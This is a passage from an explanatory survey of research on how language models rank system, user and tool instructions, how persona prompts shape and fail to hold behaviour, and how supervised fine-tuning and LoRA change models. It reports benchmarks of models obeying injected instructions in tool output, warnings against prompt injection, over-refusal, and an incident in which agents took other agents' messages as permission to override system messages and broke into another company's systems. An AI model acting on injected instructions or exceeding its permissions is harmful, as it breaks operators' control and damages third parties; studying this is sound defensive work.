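Chen and colleagues score a model by dividing its performance under conflict by its performance on the same task without one. A model that gets 80% without a conflict and 60% with one would score 75%. Training on the new examples raised this score by an average of 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, on tests that looked quite unlike the training material. Average performance on tasks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma4-12B.

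In a few cases the figure exceeded 100%, meaning that a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of excessive defence. They did not test attacks designed against the trained models. This omission matters because they present the work as a response to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of those agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override their system messages.

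### How often models keep to the ranking

The most detailed comparison is *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), which tested 32 model configurations. In some scenarios, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. The system prompt might forbid the word "example", and the user either asks the model to say it or innocently asks for "a couple of examples". In the rest, the user sets an ordinary task, such as summarising emails, and the conflicting instruction appears in a tool's output.

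The benchmark has 2,323 conflicts and 365 controls without a conflict, and each model attempted all of them five times. A model passes a conflict if it follows the higher-ranking requirement, whether or not it finishes the task.

Compliance averaged 84.6% when the user contradicted the system prompt, 69.6% when tool output contradicted the user, and 77.1% overall. GPT 5.4, in its medium setting, did best with 97.8%, and Qwen 3 235B did worst with 32.9%. On the controls, compliance averaged 96.6% and 98.3%, so most failures came from the conflicts, not from difficulty with the tasks.

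Models that did well in one kind of conflict didn't always do well in the other. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt 92.7% of the time when the user contradicted it, but only 61.2% when a tool did. The content of the instruction also made a large difference. Models resisted 94.0% of instructions in tool output to close other support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to change the language of their replies. McCauley and colleagues say they can't rule out that developers trained specifically against harmful actions.

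A model could also pass many of the tool scenarios by refusing to do anything. To check for this, the team had an automatic judge examine 10,000 passing responses. It rated 79% as fully completing the user's task and another 17% as substantially completing it, so refusals explain few of the passes.

### Firmer wording

Compliance with the ranking varies with a prompt's wording, as does accuracy on ordinary questions. In the tool scenarios, McCauley and colleagues used system prompts that contained either no warning about tool output, a brief instruction to distrust it, or a detailed warning about prompt injection. The table shows the percentage of conflicts that models passed with each type of prompt.

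| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 32 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GLM 5 | 61.4 | 70.9 | 83.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0 | 63.7 | 88.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite started with almost the same score, but the detailed warning nearly tripled Grok's and barely changed Nova's. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's failures whether a better system prompt would fix them. The warning also made models less sensitive to how the tool output presented its instruction, narrowing the gap between the least and most effective presentations from 14.8 to 7.9 points.

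When a user's message conflicted with the system prompt's rule, firmer wording of the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. The firmest version also told the model exactly how to refuse, and the average fell to 85.0%, with DeepSeek V3.1 dropping from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass at this level, models had to keep the original rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so the lower average doesn't mean that they broke the original rule more often.

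### Standing instructions for coding agents

Coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands, usually read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. Programmers exchange a lot of advice about how long this file should be and where to put the important rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested some of this advice in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. One line in the file told the agent to begin every new or modified function with a certain comment.

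Without the file, the agent wrote the comment in none of 524 functions. With a 250-line file that had the instruction near the top, it wrote the comment in 67.7% of functions, so it still failed to follow a trivial instruction about a third of the time.

File length, position within the file, and splitting the instructions among several files had no detectable effect on compliance. Compliance was between 60.0% and 67.7% for files of 25 to 500 lines, and between 61.8% and 67.7% for the five positions tested. For position and splitting, McMillan could rule out only effects larger than about 6 percentage points.

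Compliance was about the same even when a second file prohibited comments inside functions, at 64.1% with the prohibition and 63.7% without it. Both files were project instructions with the same role, so the result is little evidence of whether a model respects the ranking.

The task affected compliance more than the layout did. The agent complied in 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page and in 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also declined within sessions, with the odds falling by an average of 5.6% for each additional function. At that average rate, ten more functions would reduce a compliance rate of 68% to about 54%. The decline was uneven and varied by task, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data and says that it needs independent replication. Prompted personas can also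 fade in long conversations.

### Amplifying a system prompt

If a system prompt is too weak, a developer can also strengthen its effect by adjusting the logits. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model told to play a six-year-old. When asked for the melting point of iron, it answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. The prompt has made a childlike answer more likely, but not enough for the model to give one.

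Their method runs the model twice for every token of the response. The first run uses the target system prompt and the second uses a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The user's message and the response so far are the same in both. Subtracting the second set of logits from the first isolates what the target prompt contributes, and the software adds this difference to the target logits again, multiplied by a factor α (alpha):

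z = z_target + α × (z_target − z_default)

The software picks a token from the resulting probabilities, and both runs continue from it. When α is 0, the model behaves as it normally would under the target prompt.

Suppose that in the earlier three-token example, A begins the precise answer, B begins a polite preamble and C begins something a child might say. The numbers are invented. The target prompt adds 2 to C's logit, and each unit of α adds another 2:

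| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Target prompt, α = 0 | 65.8% | 27.3% | 6.9% |
| Target prompt, α = 1 | 45.6% | 18.9% | 35.5% |
| Target prompt, α = 2 | 13.9% | 5.8% | 80.3% |

The method amplifies every difference between the two runs, including accidental ones. If an irrelevant token has a probability of 0.01% under the default prompt and 0.1% under the target prompt, an α of 2 multiplies that 0.1% by another 100 before normalization, making the token likely enough to compete with sensible options.

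Dong and colleagues tested five open-weight models and found the largest effects when the system prompt asked for something that post-training discourages. Told to imitate a student who is bad at mathematics, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of school problems. This fell to 31.5% with α at 1 and 11% with α at 2. But setting α to 2 also reduced the model's score when it played a good student, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

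On IFEval, a test of instructions about format and length, amplification with α = 1 improved the scores of all five models. The paper reports an average gain in strict accuracy of 5.2 points, but the average from its results table is about 3.1. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.5 points, more than half of the five models' combined gain. With α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

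In another test, models were told to answer questions in one field and refuse all others. For Llama-3.1-8B, an α of 2 raised refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 81%, but also reduced acceptance of legitimate questions from 99% to 44%. The paper describes acceptance as stable, but its table shows a drop for every model.

A more specific contrast avoided most of this damage. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant who answers everything, Llama still accepted 96% of legitimate questions with α at 3 and refused 63% of off-topic ones. But it refused only 5% of off-topic questions written to trick it.

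Dong and colleagues recommend starting with an α between 0.5 and 1. The method roughly doubles the computation for each response. It also requires the model's logits, so someone who receives only a chatbot's text can't use it.

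## Personas set by a prompt: what they change and what they fail to hold fixed

A system prompt can also give a model a persona. "You are a mathematician" makes the model more likely to write as a mathematician would, even though it contains no rule about format or topics.

Developers give models expert personas hoping to get better answers. Researchers use personas to simulate people, for instance to test a survey on a model playing retirees before paying real retirees to take it. They need the persona to change only the traits specified in the prompt and to last for the whole conversation.

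### Whether an expert persona improves answers

Some earlier studies found that expert personas improved reasoning, but Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2024) tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that the effect depends on the task. They gave six open-weight models twelve personas, eight of them experts in fields such as mathematics and writing. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens to a description of about 150.

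The knowledge test was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token, so the model doesn't write an answer. In the paper's main comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the five-token label and 66.3% with the long description.

By contrast, refusals of harmful requests increased. On 79 prompts designed to get around safety training, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the number of refusals from 42 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). The short label produced about half of this gain. But the full description tells the model to keep firm boundaries against harmful content, so it is closer to an instruction to refuse than to a claim of expertise. The safety tests score only refusals, so a model that refused everything would get full marks.

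Hu and colleagues explain the split by when the model learned each ability. In their view, facts and basic reasoning come from pretraining, and a persona interferes with them. Tone, format and refusals come from post-training, which also taught the model to respond to personas, so a persona strengthens them. For example, without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it added 3 and 6 and counted nine outcomes. But a writing persona improved a request for feedback on a report by adding a subject line and specific questions.

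The results for individual models are less consistent. The table shows MT-Bench scores without a persona and with the persona matched to each type of question. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. Another language model marked the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MT-Bench score | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
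| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 → 50.5 | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 → 34.4 | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The paper says that personas consistently improve writing and role-play, but Mistral-7B's scores fell in both, with role-play dropping from 8.60 to 7.05. Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, so differences of half a point between categories may be noise. Matching the expert to the question made little difference on this test. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.53 with the matching expert and averaged 7.61 across all twelve personas.

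Most of Llama's large drop on MMLU comes from the social science questions, where accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The persona for these questions was a "helpful assistant" with no special expertise, and the same persona lowered Llama's accuracy by only about six points on a group of miscellaneous subjects. The drop probably isn't a loss of knowledge. The persona plausibly made some answer letters more likely whatever the question, or made the model likely to begin with a sentence instead of a letter. Either would sharply lower a score based on the next token, even if the model could still write out the right answer.

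The two R1 models had been fine-tuned on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, none of which contained safety material. They refused almost nothing, and no persona changed that. Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that remains after training.

PRISM is designed to keep the benefits of persona prompts without the losses. The model writes questions suited to each persona and answers them with and without the persona prompt. It then compares each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and keeps the persona's answer only if it is judged better both times. A small set of added weights learns to reproduce these answers without the persona prompt, and a gate switches those weights on or off for each question.

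PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 68.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but lost part of the gain in refusals. Qwen's average refusal rate was 63.7%, against 67.3% with the persona prompt, and Llama's stayed at its original 52.9%. The PRISM tests used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how much accuracy a much larger model would lose with a persona.

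### Whether a persona changes only what it names

To study how appetite for risk affects business decisions, a researcher might describe two imaginary users to a model, one who likes risk and one who avoids it, and compare the choices it predicts for each. The comparison works only if the two users are otherwise alike. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they usually aren't. When the prompt changed only the user's attitude to risk, models also changed which colour of phone case they predicted the user would pick.

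On the Bayesian account, a persona is evidence about everything that goes with it in the training text. If people who like risk also tend to like bright colours in that text, a good predictor given a risk-loving persona should make a bright phone case more likely when the prompt doesn't mention colour. The researcher can try to prevent this by specifying the colour preference too, and Ren and colleagues tested how well that works.

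The experiment has three conditions. In the Bare condition, the prompt gives only the user's attitude to risk. The Directional condition adds a definite preference, such as a strong liking for muted finishes. The Neutral condition instead adds that the user has no consistent preference about colour saturation. In one task, the model chooses between a vivid tangerine case and a muted pewter one that are otherwise equivalent. In another, it chooses between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales. Changing the attitude to risk should affect the choice of region, but in the Directional and Neutral conditions it should not affect the choice of case.

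The measure of unwanted change is the total variation distance between the model's choices for the two users:

S = ½ × Σᵢ | P₊(i) − P₋(i) |

P₊(i) is the probability of choosing option i when the user likes risk, and P₋(i) is the probability when the user avoids it. With two options, S is the difference between P₊(i) and P₋(i) for either option. If the risk-lover picks tangerine 70% of the time and the risk-avoider 50% of the time, S is 0.20. If both picked tangerine 80% of the time, S would be zero, because a neutral user doesn't have to choose evenly. The team calculated S separately for each order and labelling of the options before averaging, so that a shift towards tangerine in one format couldn't cancel out a shift away from it in another.

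A model that ignored the persona would also have an S of zero, so the researchers checked that the attitude to risk still affected the sales decision at least 90% as strongly as in the Bare condition. In the Directional condition, they also checked that the model followed the stated colour preference.

The main test used 477 "worlds" and five open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Each world combined one of 40 question templates with a rule for how the imaginary user values the options. In every rule, the trait the researchers varied had no effect on the unrelated choice. Some worlds paired the user's attitude to risk with a preference about colour, and others paired attitude to time with a preference about sound. The researchers chose the wording of the prompts beforehand, using a separate set of 162 worlds.

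Ren and colleagues counted a world as shifted if S was above 0.15. Depending on the model, 0% to 3.6% of worlds shifted when the prompt stated a definite preference, and 37.7% to 76.3% shifted when it stated a lack of preference. They call this difference the neutrality gap. On 160 newly written questions, 51% to 81% of items were still above the threshold with a stated lack of preference, while with a definite preference at most one of 320 comparisons was above it for any model.

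The neutral statement also failed in a consistent way. In the main test, models shifted under both the Bare and the Neutral prompt in 1,240 cases, and the two shifts went in the same direction in 1,237 of them. If the neutral statement had merely confused the models, we would expect many of the shifts to reverse. It seems instead to have left the original association in place.

A user's attitude to time also affected the models' choice between horizontal and vertical layouts, so the models can't only be matching intensity with intensity, such as high risk with vivid colours. When the choice was between red and blue of equal saturation, OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B shifted on almost none of the 40 items, whereas Gemma-2-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B shifted on more than four-fifths.

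Not every such shift is clearly an error of prediction. A real person who claims to have no leaning may still have a slight one, and a model that predicts people well could account for that. But someone running an experiment has asked for two users who differ in only one trait, and the models don't produce them.

### Damage to an experiment

Ren and colleagues also tested how the neutrality gap would affect a simulated study. They gave the models 60 choices between two investment funds and stated that the user had no colour preference. Irrelevant colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points, even though the funds' returns stayed the same. When asked, the models still correctly reported that the user had no colour preference, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

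A researcher could avoid neutral statements by giving every imaginary user a definite preference, but the sample would then contain no indifferent people, and the added preference can have side effects of its own. For example, telling the models that the user liked muted colours also made risky sales decisions less common. In the main test, the negative preferences, including the one for muted colours, reduced the effect of the intended trait to 82.2% of its original size for Qwen3-32B and to an average of 94.2% across the five models. On the newly written questions, the average was 88.5% and the lowest figure was 76.5%.

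### Blocking the leak

The description of risk could influence the colour choice in two ways. As the model reads the persona, attention can carry information about risk into later tokens, including those of the neutral statement. When the model then processes the question and its options, it can also attend directly to the description of risk.

To separate the two routes, Ren and colleagues blocked attention from the question and options to the risk description while the model ran. This reduced the unwanted shifts by 72.1% to 87.8%, so most of the influence came by the direct route. A definite colour preference instead leaves most of the attention unchanged but overwrites the value the model assigns to each option, so the model chooses muted pewter whatever the user thinks about risk.

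Blocking attention also weakened the effect on the sales decision, because the risk description influences that decision by the same route. A precise intervention would have to leave the route open for the sales question and close it for the phone-case question. The model or the software around it would therefore have to work out which traits are relevant to each question. This is easy in the phone-case example because the experimenter chose the traits, but nobody specifies the relevant traits in an ordinary conversation.

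### Carrying persona effects over to new questions and models

When a trait changes one model's answers, researchers want to know whether the effect holds for new questions or a different model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 57 attributes, from demographics to daily habits, in seven pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version with further training.

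A persona effect can be defined as a change in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of answer A's probability to answer B's. Suppose a base model choosing between A and B gives A a probability of 50% for a cautious person and 70% for a bold one. The log odds rise from 0 to about 0.85, so the effect of boldness on that question is about 0.85.

The simplest guess is that training multiplies every persona effect by the same number. Zhou and colleagues call this shared scaling. If the multiplier is 2, the effect of boldness becomes about 1.69, and a trained model that gives A 50% for the cautious person should give A about 84% for the bold one. A more detailed guess uses a separate multiplier, or gain, for every combination of attribute and type of task, 171 in all. The researchers fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

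They score the predictions with a measure called Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared actual effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that the persona makes no difference scores 0. The sums are weighted so that each task and attribute category counts fairly.

Separate gains improved the predictions in six of the seven pairs, but usually by very little. The largest improvement was 0.031, for OLMo-3, followed by 0.021 for Tülu and 0.013 for Qwen2.5. Only the results for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 passed the strictest statistical test. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of task. OLMo-3's persona effects therefore changed in a pattern that carried over to new questions.

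The pattern didn't carry over to other models. Zhou and colleagues took the gains fitted on each pair, adjusted their overall strength to suit each of the other six, and used them to predict the effects there. The transferred gains did worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new model in 40 of the 42 transfers, and the difference was statistically significant in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but gave no significant benefit.

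Persona effects in different models still have something in common. Using one model's effects directly to predict another's gave a median Q² of 0.47, well above zero. Scaling the new model's own base effects worked better, with scores from 0.62 to 0.79. A researcher who switches models can expect some of the old result to hold, but has to measure the new model to find out how much.

Rewording the persona prompt within the same model can do similar harm. After rewording, new gains predicted the effects significantly better than rescaled old gains in all six pairs tested. Replacing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old gains remained useful in four of the six pairs. For a set of 16 psychological attributes, the old gains also remained useful across five country contexts in five models.

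Responding strongly to personas also doesn't make a model a better stand-in for people. In a separate comparison with human surveys, the trained version always responded more strongly than the base model but sometimes matched the human answers less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage, but it couldn't fix cases where the model ranked groups in the wrong order, such as when it made one group more favourable to a policy than another and the survey showed the reverse.

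### How long a persona lasts

A persona set at the start of a long conversation shares the context with a growing amount of other text. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that they kept to their personas less closely as the dialogue went on. The decline was greatest in conversations with a goal, where the model had to follow instructions and stay in character at once. Models without a persona followed instructions better at first, and the answers of models with personas gradually became more like theirs.

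Under the mixture account, one possible reason is that the model's own replies become part of the text it continues, so an early reply that sounds like the default assistant makes another such reply more likely. The same process could preserve a persona, just as an essay begun in French continues in French. Whether the persona lasts may depend on how well the first few replies fit the character, though none of these studies tests this.

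Developers can repeat the persona during the conversation to reduce drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested reminders in 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns each. Four models played students with ADHD, at two levels of intensity. Repeating the persona reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and prompting the model to reflect on its role reduced it by 22% to 27%. An instruction about specific behaviours reduced it by 87%, but no method eliminated drift.

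The instruction's advantage makes sense, because it tells the model what to do, such as change the subject halfway through an explanation, while "you have ADHD" leaves the model to work out what the student would do next. But language models rated the drift, and no people checked the ratings. A model that performs the listed behaviours more often may get better ratings without becoming a more realistic student. Simulated conversations also can't show whether a teacher would notice the drift, or whether a real pupil's behaviour would have stayed constant for 28 turns.

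Models can also drift away from the default assistant persona when no one has asked them to play another character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this drift in the models' activations.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller et al., 2026) found that periodically giving a model a personality questionnaire can be a misleading way to monitor its persona. The models' descriptions of themselves stayed stable and matched their personas, while observers rated the personas as less and less apparent in long conversations. Answering a questionnaire item mostly requires the model to look up the persona in its context, but to express the persona in a reply about something else, it has to apply the description without being asked.

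*The Personality Illusion* reports a similar result outside long conversations. Adding a persona changed the models' self-reported traits in the intended direction but had a small or inconsistent effect on their behavior in other tasks.

How well a model's answers predict its behaviour depends on the kind of question and the conversation in which it appears. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested 11 models on four behavioural tasks and compared a questionnaire on broad personality traits with one based on the theory of planned behaviour, which asks about the intention to do something specific. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, but broad traits did not.

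In separate conversations, the self-reports still predicted behaviour that depended on training, such as implicit bias, but not sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), which depended heavily on the immediate context. Personas made the self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't make behaviour match them.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) judges a persona's consistency by comparing its behaviour with its questionnaire answers. Each persona is drawn from conversations and answers the same 18 questions five times in different orders, with the median as its score. The personas also choose between actions in short scenarios and write free-form answers, which a language model marks. The paper measures consistency as the correlation between the questionnaire scores and the scores from each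 test. Without an outside standard, a high correlation can't show that a persona is accurate, because both sets of scores could be wrong in the same way. In both tests, the model also has to say what the persona would do or say in an imagined situation, which is closer to answering a questionnaire than to doing an unrelated task where the persona has to show without prompting.

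## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from example responses

A persona set by a prompt can fade over a long conversation, and it ends when the prompt is removed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a more lasting change by updating the model's weights using example responses. These examples can come from human writers, a stronger model, or the same model given a special prompt. Developers usually train the model to predict only the tokens of the response, not those of the user's message.

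### One training step

Suppose that token C comes next in an example response. The model reads the user's message and the response up to that point, and again gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The training software measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of C's probability, which is about 4.6. If the model had given C a probability of 1, the error would have been zero.

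The software then computes the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each logit rose slightly. With the softmax function, this has a very simple form:

gradient for token i = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the token's predicted probability, and yᵢ is 1 for the example token and 0 for all others. The gradients are therefore 0.70 for A, 0.29 for B and −0.99 for C. Reducing the error requires moving each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a step of size 1, taken directly on the logits, subtracts 0.70 from A's logit and 0.29 from B's, and adds 0.99 to C's. The table shows the results of this step and two more of the same size, with the gradients recalculated each time.

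| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| After one step | 58.8% | 36.7% | 4.5% |
| After two steps | 46.7% | 36.4% | 16.9% |
| After three steps | 31.4% | 27.1% | 41.6% |

The first step also makes B more likely, although B isn't the example token. A's logit fell further than B's because A had the higher probability, and B gained some of the probability A lost. In the earlier example, adding 2 to C's logit alone left the ratio of A to B unchanged.

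The gradient is small when the model already gives the example token a high probability. If C had started at 99%, its gradient would have been only −0.01. Most of the gradient in SFT therefore comes from example tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

### Effects on prompts outside the training data

Real training can't move the logits directly. It changes the weights that produce them, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The effect is easiest to calculate for the last layer, which multiplies a vector of activations, h, by a matrix of weights to get the logits. After one step on that matrix, the logits for some other prompt, with activations h′, change by

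−η × (p − y) × (h · h′)

η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. p − y is the gradient from the training example, and h · h′ is the dot product of the two activation vectors, a measure of their overlap.

Suppose η is 1 and h has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the training prompt gets the full step. A prompt with an overlap of 0.5 gets half of it. If C also started at 1% for that prompt, it rises to about 2.2%, even though the prompt wasn't in the training data. If the overlap is zero, the probabilities don't change, and if it is negative, C becomes less likely.

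Other layers share their weights between prompts too. The general formula, from Ren and Sutherland (2024), replaces the dot product with a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the logits for two inputs depend on the weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this formula to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that look like harmful ones. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

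A developer chooses the training examples, but pretraining has already largely determined the overlaps between prompts. SFT depends on these overlaps, because a model that improved only on the exact prompts in its training data would be useless. The same overlaps also cause unwanted changes in the model's responses to other prompts.

### Training a small number of added weights

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains only the small matrices that it adds to the model's existing ones:

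W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

W is the original matrix, α is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices (unrelated to the tokens). A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the layer's output. The number r is called the rank.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, which is 256 times fewer. However, the addition can respond to only eight features of the layer's input. B usually starts at zero, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, so training begins from exactly the original model.

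LoRA saves much more memory than computation. The software must still run every example through the original weights and trace the error back through them. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) counts three large matrix multiplications per layer for full fine-tuning, and two large ones plus some small ones for LoRA, so LoRA saves at most about a third of the computation.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews conflicting early results on whether LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The original LoRA paper found that ranks of 1 to 8 were enough to match full fine-tuning on GPT-3, but in 2024 Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA did worse on code and mathematics. At rank 256, it matched full fine-tuning in instruction tuning but not in continued pretraining.

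*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes much of the conflict to the amount of training data. Its researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA improved at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank versions kept up at first but then fell behind, apparently because the adapter ran out of capacity. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

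Two settings could make LoRA look worse than it is. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate would be unfair. LoRA also did badly when the researchers added it only to the attention layers, as the original paper had recommended. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights learned less than one with 240 million weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Even with good settings, LoRA's performance suffered more than full fine-tuning's when each update averaged over a large batch of examples.

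The SFT comparisons measure prediction error on text like the training data. Two models with the same error can still behave differently on other kinds of text. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA changes token predictions less than full fine-tuning does and stays closer to the model's pretrained knowledge.

### Forgetting earlier skills

SFT examples usually cover a small part of what a model can do, and the basic training objective doesn't protect the rest. A model may therefore lose skills it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) discusses evidence from 2025 that models pretrained for longer can forget more during fine-tuning.

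An average score can hide losses in individual skills. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested versions of Qwen3 separately on five skills, including calculation and listing all possible cases. SFT often greatly improved one or two skills while others fell below the base model's level. Reinforcement learning kept the skills more even. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a model with 3 billion parameters, which learned science questions faster with SFT than with reinforcement learning but forgot more.

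*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most of the forgetting to example tokens that contradict a confident prediction. C would have the same gradient of −0.99 if it had been one of a hundred equally likely tokens, but then the model would have had no confident prediction to overturn. The paper's method uses the model's uncertainty at each token to adjust how much that token counts in training. In models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the paper reports much less forgetting and no drop in performance on the target tasks. I expect the method to work less well when a developer wants to correct a confident mistake, because the model then needs to learn from exactly the tokens that contradict its prediction.

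Another option is to leave the original model unchanged and have it answer with the fine-tuned model's response in its context. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 19 pairs of models. The method scored within about two percentage points of the fine-tuned model on a mathematics test and a coding test, and within 2.2 points of the original on general skills. It also solved some problems that neither model could solve alone. But users have to wait for two models instead of one.

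### Teaching new facts

Developers often want SFT to add knowledge, such as the details of a new product. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models trained on new facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment and looked for the cause.

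The researchers first sorted questions, such as what a country's capital is, by whether the model could already answer them. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 questions it could answer and 8,000 it couldn't, and tested it on other questions it could answer before fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning.

| What the team trained | New facts in the training data | Old facts outside the training data |
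|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All weights, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only, known and new facts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only, known and new facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |

So fine-tuning on facts increases false answers, but only when the facts are new to the model. The timing of the errors also supports this. Accuracy on the old facts rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same trends.

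When the team taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A name like Bergadena produces activations that resemble those for real cities, so an update for one carries over to the others, as in the formula for the last layer. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model learned up to a million facts with almost no forgetting, so lack of space isn't the main cause.

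The attention-only result is useful to a developer who wants to teach a format but no facts. It also suggests another way to read Thinking Machines' finding, since an adapter that learns less may do less harm. Using LoRA did not by itself protect the old facts. Accuracy on them ended between 78% and 84% at every rank Kaplan and colleagues tried.

To teach facts without this damage, they used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and continued training with the new facts while penalising the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well as before, and accuracy on the known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak.

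The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After standard SFT on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on old facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting level.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) finds that false answers were more common when everything the model learned about one type of knowledge was new. This mattered more than the overall share of new facts. A company that teaches a model about its new products might therefore benefit from including older products the model already knows.

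### Training on descriptions of a behaviour

SFT examples normally demonstrate the behaviour the developer wants, but a model can also pick up a behaviour from text that only describes it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, but gave no examples of German answers. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin to an English question, without mentioning German.

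When trained on 300 copies of each statement, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without training, and the team attributed the difference to noise. When trained on 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it succeeded 17% of the time. Even small models learned to recite the descriptions, so they had stored the information, but they seldom acted on it. When the prompt named only Pangolin's maker, the model had to combine two documents, and the best score fell to 9%.

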